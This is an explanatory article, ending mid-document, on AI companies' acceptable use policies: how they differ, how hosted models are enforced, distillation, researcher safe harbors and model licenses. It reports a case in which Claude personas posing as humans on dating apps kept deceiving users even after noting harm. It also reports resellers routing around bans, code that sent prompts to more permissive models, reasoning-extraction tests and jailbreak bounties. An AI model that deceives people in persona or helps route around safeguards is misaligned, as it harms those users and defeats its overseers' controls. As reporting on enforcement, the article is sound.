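# Acceptable use policies for AI models

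## What do acceptable use policies forbid, and who writes them?

An acceptable use policy is the part of an AI company's terms, or of a model's license, that lists what users may not do with the model. Websites, schools, employers and public libraries had such policies long before AI companies did. The makers of large AI models adopted them because their products are so general. A system that can write almost any text can write a phishing email as easily as a cover letter, and the developer can hardly remove one ability without damaging the other, so the rules apply to the person using the model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, call their documents usage policies. Google, which makes Gemini, has a prohibited use policy.

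Acceptable use policies bind users because they form part of a contract. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), a Stanford survey, finds that a company that runs a model on its own servers usually puts the policy into its terms of service, while a company that lets people download the model's weights (its trained parameters) can write the restrictions into a copyright license instead. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* let a business use Claude only in compliance with the Usage Policy, and under its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) an individual agrees to the policy by using the service. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* also require users to comply with its policy. If a user breaks the rules, the company can limit or close the account.

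A model card, the fact sheet that a developer publishes with a new model, often lists "out-of-scope" uses too. Klyman notes that licenses and terms of service seldom refer to the model card, so a user who ignores its list usually doesn't breach either one.

Rules for the model's own behavior overlap with the acceptable use policy but are separate from it. Developers train a model to refuse some requests, or add a classifier (a smaller automated system that scores text for signs of a forbidden use), and much of that work supports the policy. But developers also train their models to be polite without forbidding users to generate rude text. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a blocked output does not by itself indicate a violation. A user can also break the policy with text that no filter would stop. For example, a landlord who has Claude rank rental applicants and rejects the bottom half without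 a qualified person's review violates Anthropic's rules on housing decisions, even if every sentence Claude wrote was harmless.

### Thirty policies in 2024

Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. Nineteen were headquartered in the United States, and 12 released the weights of their main model. Klyman went through each policy line by line and added every distinct prohibited use to a list, which came to 127 entries. Klyman then went through all the policies again and recorded, for each entry, a one if the policy named it in near-identical language and a zero if it did not.

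Misinformation and harassment led the list, with 26 policies naming each. Privacy violations, discrimination and child sexual abuse material followed with 21 each. Far fewer developers mentioned political content (9), medical advice (8), weapons (7) or surveillance (7). Klyman suggests that more policies name misinformation than child sexual abuse material because some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability, but the counts are weak evidence for this. All 30 policies also forbid illegal content in general, which already covers child sexual abuse material, so a developer may have seen no need to name it. Much misinformation is legal, so a developer who wants to forbid it has to name it.

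The lists ranged from 69 of the 127 prohibitions in Anthropic's policy to six in that of the Technology Innovation Institute, the Emirati developer of the Falcon models. OpenAI's and Cohere's policies each contained 46, and Perplexity's contained 12. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, listed more prohibitions on average than developers who kept their weights private (24.5 against 20), although they have the least power to enforce them. Many open-weight developers reuse standard licenses that already include a long list. Klyman also suggests that developers lose little by adding a ban they cannot enforce anyway.

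These differences are a practical problem for cloud companies that resell many developers' models. Klyman measured agreement between two policies as the share of the 127 entries that both policies forbade or neither did. By that measure, Anthropic's policy had less than 60% agreement with the policy of each other developer whose models Amazon Web Services distributed, so Amazon would have had to enforce several quite different policies at once. Two short policies tend to score high on this measure because most entries are forbidden by neither, and part of Anthropic's low score comes from the length of its list.

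### The same uses under three current policies

Companies have rewritten their rules since then. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026. Anthropic's current text took effect on November 12, a month after Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced it. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older, and Google described it in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* as simpler wording with no new rules.

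| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans development, procurement and use, conventional weapons included | Bans design, production and testing, and software for targeting or fire control | No separate rule; general bans on illegal activity, violence and terrorism apply |
| Tracking people | Bans live biometric identification in public spaces, and crime prediction based solely on profiling | Bans tracking people without consent by location, biometrics or online activity; names predictive policing | One line against tracking or monitoring people without their consent |
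| Decisions on jobs, housing, insurance and the like | Human review of automated high-stakes actions | Review by a qualified person, and notice to the individual that AI was involved | Human supervision where an automated decision could damage someone's rights |
| Sexual content | Bans sexual violence, non-consensual material and any sexualization of minors; no general ban on adult content | Bans all sexually explicit content | Bans sexually explicit content such as pornography |

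Google's policy is brief but not necessarily permissive. A customer cannot tell from the text whether the ban on facilitating violence covers software for a missile. Google has further discretion because it reserves the right to make exceptions where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. Anthropic's more detailed policy leaves less open to interpretation. For example, an insurer can read in advance that, where the law allows, Claude may approve payment of a claim without human review, but a refusal must involve a qualified person.

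Policies this detailed need frequent revision. Anthropic updates its policy every year, and the November 2026 version adds rules for equipment that Claude controls directly. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and limits on speed, force or dose must not depend on the model's output. The new version also bans sustained and needless cruelty toward the models.

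### OpenAI's rules since 2021

The changelog of OpenAI's policy goes back to February 2021, when the company decided case by case which applications developers could build on its models. Its guidelines listed the uses it would almost always approve and those it disallowed. One of the earliest changelog entries confirms that OpenAI disallowed applications that generated tweets or Instagram posts.

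OpenAI ended this system in the autumn of 2022. From October, developers who followed the policies no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. From November, they no longer had to register applications, and OpenAI instead monitored launched applications for violations, both automatically and manually. Manual review before launch probably could not have kept pace with the number of developers.

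OpenAI has since rewritten its policy several times. In February 2023 it merged its separate rules for use cases and for content. The January 2024 version combined universal policies with guidance for particular services, and dropped an explicit ban on military use. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced that arrangement with a single set of rules for all its products.

Small changes of wording can matter a good deal in these policies. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbade the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's note for companies that use AI, linked the rule to new laws in California and other states that require professional oversight of AI in health care. The 2026 version forbids building or offering AI tools that give *others* such tailored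 advice. This seems to cover a company that sells an AI lawyer, but not a tenant who asks ChatGPT about their own lease.

The version of November 20, 2026 also brings back prior approval, this time for intermediaries, which are services that give their users direct access to another company's model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) mentions model routers and AI gateways, which pass a customer's requests on to a model. An approved intermediary must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, examine suspected misuse and align enforcement across its services. An app that uses an OpenAI model only to power its own features needs no approval. Unlike in 2021, OpenAI relies on monitoring to oversee these apps. OpenAI said the rule is meant to keep safeguards consistent wherever people reach its models.

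### Limits on who may use a model

Some clauses in these policies concern the customer's identity or business plans more than any harm. Of the 30 developers Klyman examined, 16 prohibited using their models to build a competing service, and six others prohibited distillation, which means training another model on the outputs. OpenAI's new text, which is unusually thorough on this point, bars customers from using the company's models to write training tasks for a rival model, grade that model's answers or filter its data. The ban also covers contractors who do this work without training any model themselves.

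OpenAI cites safety as the reason for its ban on training competing models on its outputs, since a model trained this way can gain the capabilities without the safeguards. This concern is real, but it applies to any model trained on those outputs. OpenAI bans only models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for its own, so the ban plainly has a commercial motive. Klyman objects that such bans restrict the supply of training data and concentrate the market.

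Anthropic also restricts access by location and ownership. Its terms already barred use in certain regions, including China, but companies from those regions got access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the bar to organizations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever those organizations operate. Anthropic argued that the law in such places can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these customers could distill its models and compete with American firms. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

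The update of November 12, 2026, which Anthropic called a clarification, restated the test. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the bar applies to entities incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, and to entities majority-owned or controlled by people or organizations there. The 50% rule of 2025 had mentioned only companies as owners, so the new wording covers individual shareholders more clearly. Its application looks uneven so far. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), some users described account closures after they verified their identity with a Chinese passport, while others still had access. The rule applies regardless of conduct, so a shipping firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent company cannot use Claude even to translate invoices.

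### Political content from 2024 to 2026

Companies' rules on political uses of their models differ widely, even though these uses are mostly legal. Klyman counted nine developers that explicitly prohibited political uses such as campaigning or lobbying, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, Meta or Amazon.

During the 2024 elections, a campaign could not use ChatGPT or Claude to draft its leaflets without breaking its contract. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) describes a policy against both campaigning and election interference. Google focused more on restricting its model than its customers, and limited the election questions that its Gemini chatbot would answer. In January 2024, OpenAI enforced its ban against Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a political action committee that supported him.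 OpenAI suspended Delphi's account even though the bot carried a notice that it was an AI.

Anthropic dropped its blanket ban in 2025 after users complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, according to its *Usage Policy update*. The new version prohibited deception, disruption of democratic processes and the targeting of voters. Those rules were in force for the US midterms on November 3, 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the general ban on personalized vote targeting also lapsed nine days later.

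Anthropic's current policy focuses on deception. It bans mass calls to voters that hide that they are AI-generated, made-up statements attributed to candidates, and false information about voting procedures. A new section bans networks of fake accounts and invented news sites, whether used for commercial or political purposes. Read literally, these rules now allow a campaign to have Claude write a different honest letter to every voter.

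OpenAI's policy still forbids political campaigning and lobbying, along with election interference, and its October 2026 change note mentions no change to this rule. On this subject, Google's policy forbids only misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes that are made in order to deceive. At the midterms, using a model to write a truthful campaign leaflet therefore breached OpenAI's contract but was acceptable under Google's. Under Anthropic's, it depended on whether the campaign had aimed the leaflet at particular voters.

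It is hard to tell how much difference any of this made. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that about 0.002% of them, or roughly five, contained requests that broke the company's election rules. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) again describes misuse as rare, although about 10% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics on election day. These are the company's own figures, and the share of conversations is a weak measure of organized deception because one operator with a few accounts can fill a whole network of websites. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude in this way.

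### Who decides, and who answers for misuse

No legislature had a say in any of these changes. Klyman's main complaint about acceptable use policies is that developers write them without users or outside partners, and choose what to forbid largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. A corporate customer may negotiate better terms, but an individual has to accept the standard ones.

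A campaign that dislikes one company's rules can go to another, as the midterms showed. Some models carry no use restrictions at all. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral-8x7B model, and Elon Musk's xAI its Grok-1, under a standard open-source license. But competition between suppliers protects customers, and the people these policies are supposed to protect are often not customers. A voter deceived by a fake news site gains nothing from the variety of terms on offer, and Klyman argues that gaps between policies can make misuse easier. Customers' choice is also limited because a handful of cloud companies distribute most of the leading models.

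Companies have also sought outside views. Klyman describes a project in which researchers surveyed Americans about how language models should behave and used the answers to retrain an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reported that the company was working with three outside organizations, including The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, to review how its models handle political conversations and free expression. Both projects concern what the models will say, and neither let the public help decide what customers may do with them. For the policy itself, Anthropic cites feedback from its customers, who are not a neutral sample of the people affected.

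Klyman also argues that the policies shift responsibility, and with it liability, from the developer to the user. For instance, the license for Meta's Llama models requires users to indemnify Meta against third parties' claims over their use of the model. This is an ordinary arrangement between two companies with lawyers, but it makes much less sense for someone in a crisis who asks a chatbot about self-harm. The ban on such content makes that person a rule-breaker, even though the developer is far better placed to prevent the harm. Who bears responsibility matters more as models act on their own, because Anthropic's policy makes users responsible for actions their AI agents take through browsers and other tools.

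Some clauses favor the customer. In its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI agrees to indemnify business customers who build on its models against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property, with some exceptions. A contract also binds only its parties, so an indemnity can determine whether Meta or its user bears the cost of a claim, but it does not stop an injured outsider from suing Meta.

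Governments have begun to build on these private rules. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that integrate the models into their own systems but, as Klyman points out, does not require providers to enforce those policies. China's rules of July 2023 go further by requiring providers to act against users who employ their services for illegal activities, with measures ranging from warnings to suspension. Guidance issued in February 2024 adds 31 risks that developers must address, and the Chinese developers Baidu and DeepSeek have adopted its language in their own terms, which ban subverting state power and damaging the honor of the state. A public authority in China therefore already writes part of the list of forbidden uses, and it has used that power to censor political speech. Whether public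 authorship would make these policies more legitimate depends on which authority writes them and whether people can vote it out.

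## How do companies enforce the rules on models they host?

When a model runs on its developer's servers, every prompt and answer passes through them, so the developer can check a request before answering it, record what a customer does, and close the account. Enforcement usually starts with automated checks, where the model may refuse or a classifier may block the exchange. If signs of abuse build up, a person may investigate and then warn, suspend or ban the user, who can appeal. In serious cases the company also informs the authorities or other companies.

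### From refusal to referral

A model trained to refuse prohibited requests can do so instantly and at almost no cost, but it can judge a request only from the conversation it sees. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas running on Claude talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Claude stayed in character in practically every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user had disclosed a serious illness, but still answered in persona.

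A classifier runs separately from the model, so it can block a request that the model would have answered. Anthropic's biology classifiers limited one researcher, who was planning bird flu experiments, to the company's weakest models, whose help Anthropic judged to be mostly clerical. The classifiers let through most of the work on two other projects, on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, but these projects concerned new compounds that could become either drugs or poisons. Anthropic concedes that no classifier can reliably determine a user's intent in such fields.

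Investigators can see more than either system because they can compare many conversations and accounts, along with payment and network data. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information as the sources of their leads. One user, who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, had Claude request quotes, draft tenders and look up suppliers. The requests were mundane individually, but together they showed an attempt to get European goods past export controls.

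Anthropic can warn a user who breaks its rules, or suspend or close their account. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations and opening an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban. If an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported location, Anthropic can require proof of identity, and it bans users who don't provide it. Banned users can appeal by logging in, and those on consumer plans can still export their data.

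Banning a user doesn't stop what they do elsewhere, so companies sometimes report cases to outside organizations. OpenAI and Anthropic both report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026, most of them after software matched an upload to the digital fingerprint of a known file. For other offenses, Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", so the company decides which cases qualify. In the dating case, it also told other AI developers how the studio had used their models, and told Apple and Google how the apps had got past store review.

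### When the developer cannot see the user

These steps work less well when users reach a model through another company. A cloud company that sells access to a model has its own customer records, and the developer may learn only what their agreement provides for. Anthropic, for instance, says it scans for child abuse images on its "first-party services". Some customers also pay for zero data retention, under which nobody stores their prompts and outputs. A classifier can in principle still block a single request, but investigators can't review a customer's past requests.

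An intermediary can also make many users look like one. Anthropic found an account that was relaying traffic for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them drafted an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. Stolen access keys are even harder to deal with, because the traffic appears to come from the key's rightful owner. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. OpenAI's new approval rule for intermediaries addresses the relays, at least when the intermediary is a legitimate business that will apply.

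### Threat reports

OpenAI has published reports on misuse of its models since early 2024, and Anthropic published three in 2025 before its long report of September 2026. Both companies write them as case studies. Anthropic's reports cover cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation. A typical case describes who the users seem to have been, what they did with Claude and how the company responded, and often lists web addresses that other companies can search for in their own records. Anthropic also estimates "uplift", meaning how much faster, wider or deeper AI made the harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) stresses that people who misuse AI combine it with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several models.

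Anthropic picks its most notable misuse cases to report and says they are not typical, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. Anthropic has also analyzed 832 accounts it banned for cyber violations between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample is broader, but it also includes only people who were caught.

OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, asking for social media posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the comments and images blamed data centers for families' rising electricity bills. OpenAI could read the instructions behind the comments, whereas a social network would have seen only the comments themselves. It banned the accounts. The model had saved the users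 some writing and translation, but the campaign apparently had little effect. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI gave it the lowest rating on a scale of how far such operations spread, and found no evidence that it reached genuine audiences. A Russia-linked operation that OpenAI described in August did somewhat better. Most of its posts drew few views, but its Telegram channels had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each, according to Fortune (2026).

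In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier automatically blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The application named a military research institute, so investigators looked further and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform disguised where its traffic came from, and its developers reached Claude through resellers. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the authorities and other affected AI companies.

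The ban was rather ineffective, since the operator was back within days and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that retain no data. The classifier worked well on the original request, blocking every exchange connected with it, so Claude gave no help. Later, Claude edited some of the team's research papers and wrote much of the code that sent sensitive biology prompts to more permissive models. The developer had presented that code as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

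### What the ban figures can and cannot show

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives totals for the first half of 2026, and an earlier edition from Anthropic covers the half-year before.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
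| Successful appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold. About the same share of banned users appealed, but an appeal was three times as likely to succeed. The totals are consistent with more mistakes by Anthropic, more lenient reviewers, or a change in the mix of banned users.

The rate of wrongful bans can't be calculated from the 10.6%, or from the 42,000 reversals as a share of all bans (0.4%), because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. A reseller who loses one of 5,000 throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal, and a student who loses a free account by mistake may open another or go to a competitor. If one in a hundred of the roughly 11 million bans that nobody appealed was wrong, there would be another 110,000 wrongful bans, more than twice the number Anthropic reversed, and the published figures would be the same. Anthropic also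 decides the appeals itself.

These figures exclude violations that the company missed. If misuse grew faster than enforcement, a company could ban eight times as many accounts and still miss a larger share of violations. The totals also mix misuse with breaches of the terms of service and the regional rules, and they count accounts rather than operators, though one operator may hold thousands. To estimate what gets through, a company would have to check a random sample of unflagged conversations for violations. Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 conversations before the midterms came closer to this, but only for its election rules. To estimate wrongful bans, a company could have outsiders re-examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

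### Resale and distillation

Much of the recent enforcement protects the companies' own technology from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A single prompt rarely reveals it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives the example of a request for expert data analysis, which is harmless on its own but suggests distillation when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had attributed further campaigns to seven labs in China. The largest, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July.

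Outsiders can seldom check such attributions. On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had begun by early July. It involved more than 15,000 accounts, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). OpenAI linked part of the operation to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that the company offered no hard evidence. Anthropic has published more detail on Moonshot. It says that Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to secretly pass almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, and saved at least some of the answers for training. Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, but their code, passwords and surveillance footage ended up in Anthropic's records, where its investigators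 examined them.

Bans alone have not stopped distillation. Anthropic reports that when it closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also try to make what distillers collect less useful. The most valuable part is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and customers now see only a summary of it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, sets out several further protections. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the results of OpenAI's test, in which six AI models tried to extract reasoning from an earlier turn of a conversation. They succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against the better-protected GPT-6.2 Astra.

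Real attackers may do better than six test models. Anthropic watched one lab send over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then build a larger campaign on the few that worked. Summaries of a model's reasoning are also useful to a distiller. In cybersecurity tests run by OpenAI, a student model trained on exact reasoning mostly beat one trained on summaries, but after a further round of training it stayed ahead only when both models had plenty of computing power for each answer.

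Strict enforcement by one company can also push the problem onto another. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up on extracting cyber skills from Claude Fable, and that its employees switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Such switching gives competitors a reason to cooperate, and Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about distillation. Identity checks for every new customer would probably do more, but they would also put off honest customers. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that the leading companies' efforts against misuse have had "mixed success" and pointed to this trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping access easy.

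### The account closures of November 2026

On November 7, 2026, OpenAI users began reporting that they had lost their accounts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described unverified complaints from people with free developer accounts, shared team accounts and $200-a-month Pro subscriptions. Most said they had received no email beforehand. One developer lost access to years of saved chats. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from a Chinese AI news outlet, reported that the closures also affected accounts that had resold free credits, accounts registered in countries with lower prices, and student accounts. Some users insisted they had never resold or shared anything.

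OpenAI had not publicly explained the closures when 机器之心 published its article the next day, so people were guessing at the reasons. The more plausible guesses were that OpenAI was cracking down on resale and distillation, following up on new limits on how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card, or clearing out accounts before its new usage policy took effect on November 20. Others suspected that OpenAI was freeing up computing capacity for a new model, or joked that a manager newly hired from Anthropic had brought the practice with them.

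OpenAI confirmed in a statement on November 20 that it was banning accounts on this scale. According to 新智元, the company had been closing whole networks of accounts linked to distillation, from thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace had increased since the summer. This makes it more likely that the accounts closed on November 7 belonged to such networks, but does not establish it. Banning whole networks also risks catching bystanders, since a customer who shares a payment card or an internet connection with a reseller can look like part of the operation.

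### A safe harbor for researchers

机器之心 recalled that OpenAI had banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after some reverse engineering. OpenAI restored the account 11 days later, apologized, and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. Researchers who look for flaws in a model constantly risk being banned because they have to send it the same prompts an attacker would. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards.

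In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that fear of bans and lawsuits deterred independent research. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They said the companies' own access programs were no substitute because the companies chose who took part. They proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Companies would also protect these researchers' accounts, either by letting universities or other independent bodies vet the researchers or by committing to a transparent appeals process. More than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed an open letter in support.

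Companies have reasons to be cautious. The lab that tried 12,000 extraction techniques on Claude would have looked much like a diligent academic. According to Anthropic, a criminal who had broken into several companies claimed that two of them had paid him official rewards for reporting security flaws. And once someone publishes a jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards), anyone can use it until the developer blocks it.

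These concerns apply mostly to the technical half of the safe harbor, which protects researchers' accounts. A company gives up little by promising not to sue, since it can withhold the promise from anyone who breaks the disclosure rules. A safe harbor also would not require the company to answer dangerous requests, because its classifiers could keep blocking them and only the penalties would change. Protecting accounts is harder because someone has to decide who counts as a researcher before the testing starts. Independent vetting seems the best solution, although the vetting bodies would need funding and a way to handle applicants from countries the company does not serve.

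Companies mostly decide for themselves who may test their safeguards or receive exceptions to their rules. Anthropic invited selected testers in 2024 to a bug bounty that paid up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 to vetted applicants who signed a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's current policy permits research, evaluation and benchmarking if nobody uses the results to train a competing model, and lets the company grant specific partners exceptions from other rules. Anthropic accepts applications from cybersecurity and biomedical organizations for Claude Mythos 5.2, and now argues that trusted-access programs are the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities. These arrangements are much more useful to a hospital or security firm than to a critic the company would rather not invite.

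### How opaque is enforcement?

Klyman complained in 2024 that developers publish little about how they enforce their policies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard Klyman also worked on, offers a rough check. For the May 2024 edition, Bommasani, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues graded 14 developers on 100 indicators, including whether a developer discloses how it enforces its usage policy and whether users can appeal. The average score was 58, up from 37 the previous October. It fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, which found companies especially opaque about how people use their models after release and the effects of that use. Part of the fall comes from new indicators and newly graded companies.

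The index measures disclosure, so a company can score well for describing an appeals process that almost never reverses a ban. Anthropic's totals and the case studies from Anthropic and OpenAI give much more information about outcomes than a statement that enforcement happens. But Anthropic does not break down its 11.4 million bans by the rule broken or separate people from throwaway accounts. OpenAI's "tens of thousands" a week is an upper figure for a single kind of violation.

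The EU's Digital Services Act requires Anthropic to report on content moderation, enforcement and complaints. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes automated detection and reports from users. The requirement covers only certain features of Claude.ai, so it leaves out most business use of the model.

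## Can a license control a model that anyone can download?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run their own copies without the developer knowing, so it can't read their prompts or ban their accounts. Some further training can also remove the refusals the model learned. The developer still has a license, but it only helps if people follow it or a court will enforce it.

### The Llama license

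A person accepts Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model. They may then copy, modify and distribute Llama for free. The license incorporates a separate acceptable use policy, so anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the license.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans much of what the policies for hosted models ban, such as fraud, malware and unlicensed medical practice. It also bans military uses, and it bans operating critical infrastructure and heavy machinery as too dangerous. Users may not remove safety measures. People and companies based in the EU get no license to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, but they may use other companies' products built on these models.

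Anyone who distributes Llama, a modified version of it, or a product containing either must include a copy of the license agreement and display the words "Built with Llama". Licensees also agree not to let others use the model in forbidden ways.

One clause requires a company to get separate permission from Meta, which can refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before a version's release. A company that passes that limit later keeps its license to that version. Fortune (2023) noted that the clause fit poorly with Meta's announcement of Llama 2 as open source.

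Other clauses protect Meta. Licensees must indemnify Meta against third-party claims, and a licensee who sues Meta over intellectual property in the model loses the license. Meta can also terminate the agreement for any breach, after which the licensee must delete the model. California courts have exclusive jurisdiction.

The biggest change between versions concerned rival models. Meta prohibited licensees from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model, and kept this ban for Llama 3. Meta dropped the ban in its *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* of July 2024. Under the Llama 4 license, developers may train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distribute the result, its name must begin with "Llama".

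Meta's newer Muse models come under two very different licenses. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, a model card from August 2026, lists Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license with no list of forbidden uses. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) called this a step up from the "janky" Llama licenses. Two months later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a much larger model under a new Muse Model License.

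Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, criticized the new license for combining nearly every restriction of recent years. The license includes an acceptable use policy and a "Built with Muse" rule, and it covers modified versions and outputs. A company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate license. That affects far more companies than the 700-million-user test did, since many firms with no consumer product earn $240 million a year.

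### Responsible AI Licenses

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) date from a 2018 proposal for behavioral-use licenses, which permit copying and modification but forbid listed uses. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) argued for these licenses on the grounds that ethical guidelines were unenforceable and legislation was slow. Developers worried about misuse could keep a model on their own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, but many researchers wanted to share their work. A license would let them share it and still object to uses such as mass surveillance.

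BigScience, an international research collaboration, wrote such a license in 2022 for BLOOM, its multilingual language model. Among other things, the license forbade using BLOOM to break the law, spread verifiably false information or predict whether a person would commit a crime. BigScience (2022) then adapted it into a general license, OpenRAIL-M, which other developers could attach to their own models. "Open" means that users may freely modify and redistribute the model, including commercially.

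Anyone who distributes an OpenRAIL model or a modified version of it must include the same restrictions in their own terms and notify the next user. They may otherwise choose their own terms. Modified versions include new models trained on the original's outputs to imitate it. The requirement to pass on prohibitions resembles "copyleft" in open-source software, which requires people who reuse code to pass on the same freedoms they received.

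These licenses spread quickly. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI*, examined 174,163 licensed repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. RAIL licenses covered 209 repositories in September 2022 and 41,700 in January 2024, or 24% of the total. Only Apache was more common, at 38%. But RAIL ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT (another permissive license) and Creative Commons.

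Image generators were the most common type of model under these licenses because Stable Diffusion, a popular one, had adopted them. A hobbyist who retrains Stable Diffusion and uploads the result has to keep its restrictions, so inherited terms probably account for much of the growth in the licenses' use. This is some evidence that the restrictions pass to derivative models as intended, at least formally. Llama's terms spread similarly, and Klyman cites more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face that use the Llama 2 license.

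McDuff and colleagues also compared 77 clauses from seven licenses. Nearly all the licenses covered discrimination, disinformation and illegal acts, but the wording varied. One of the four developers they interviewed said that licensing was "not our expertise". The paper therefore recommends standard clauses that developers can select for a particular field, such as medicine.

### Would a court enforce the restrictions?

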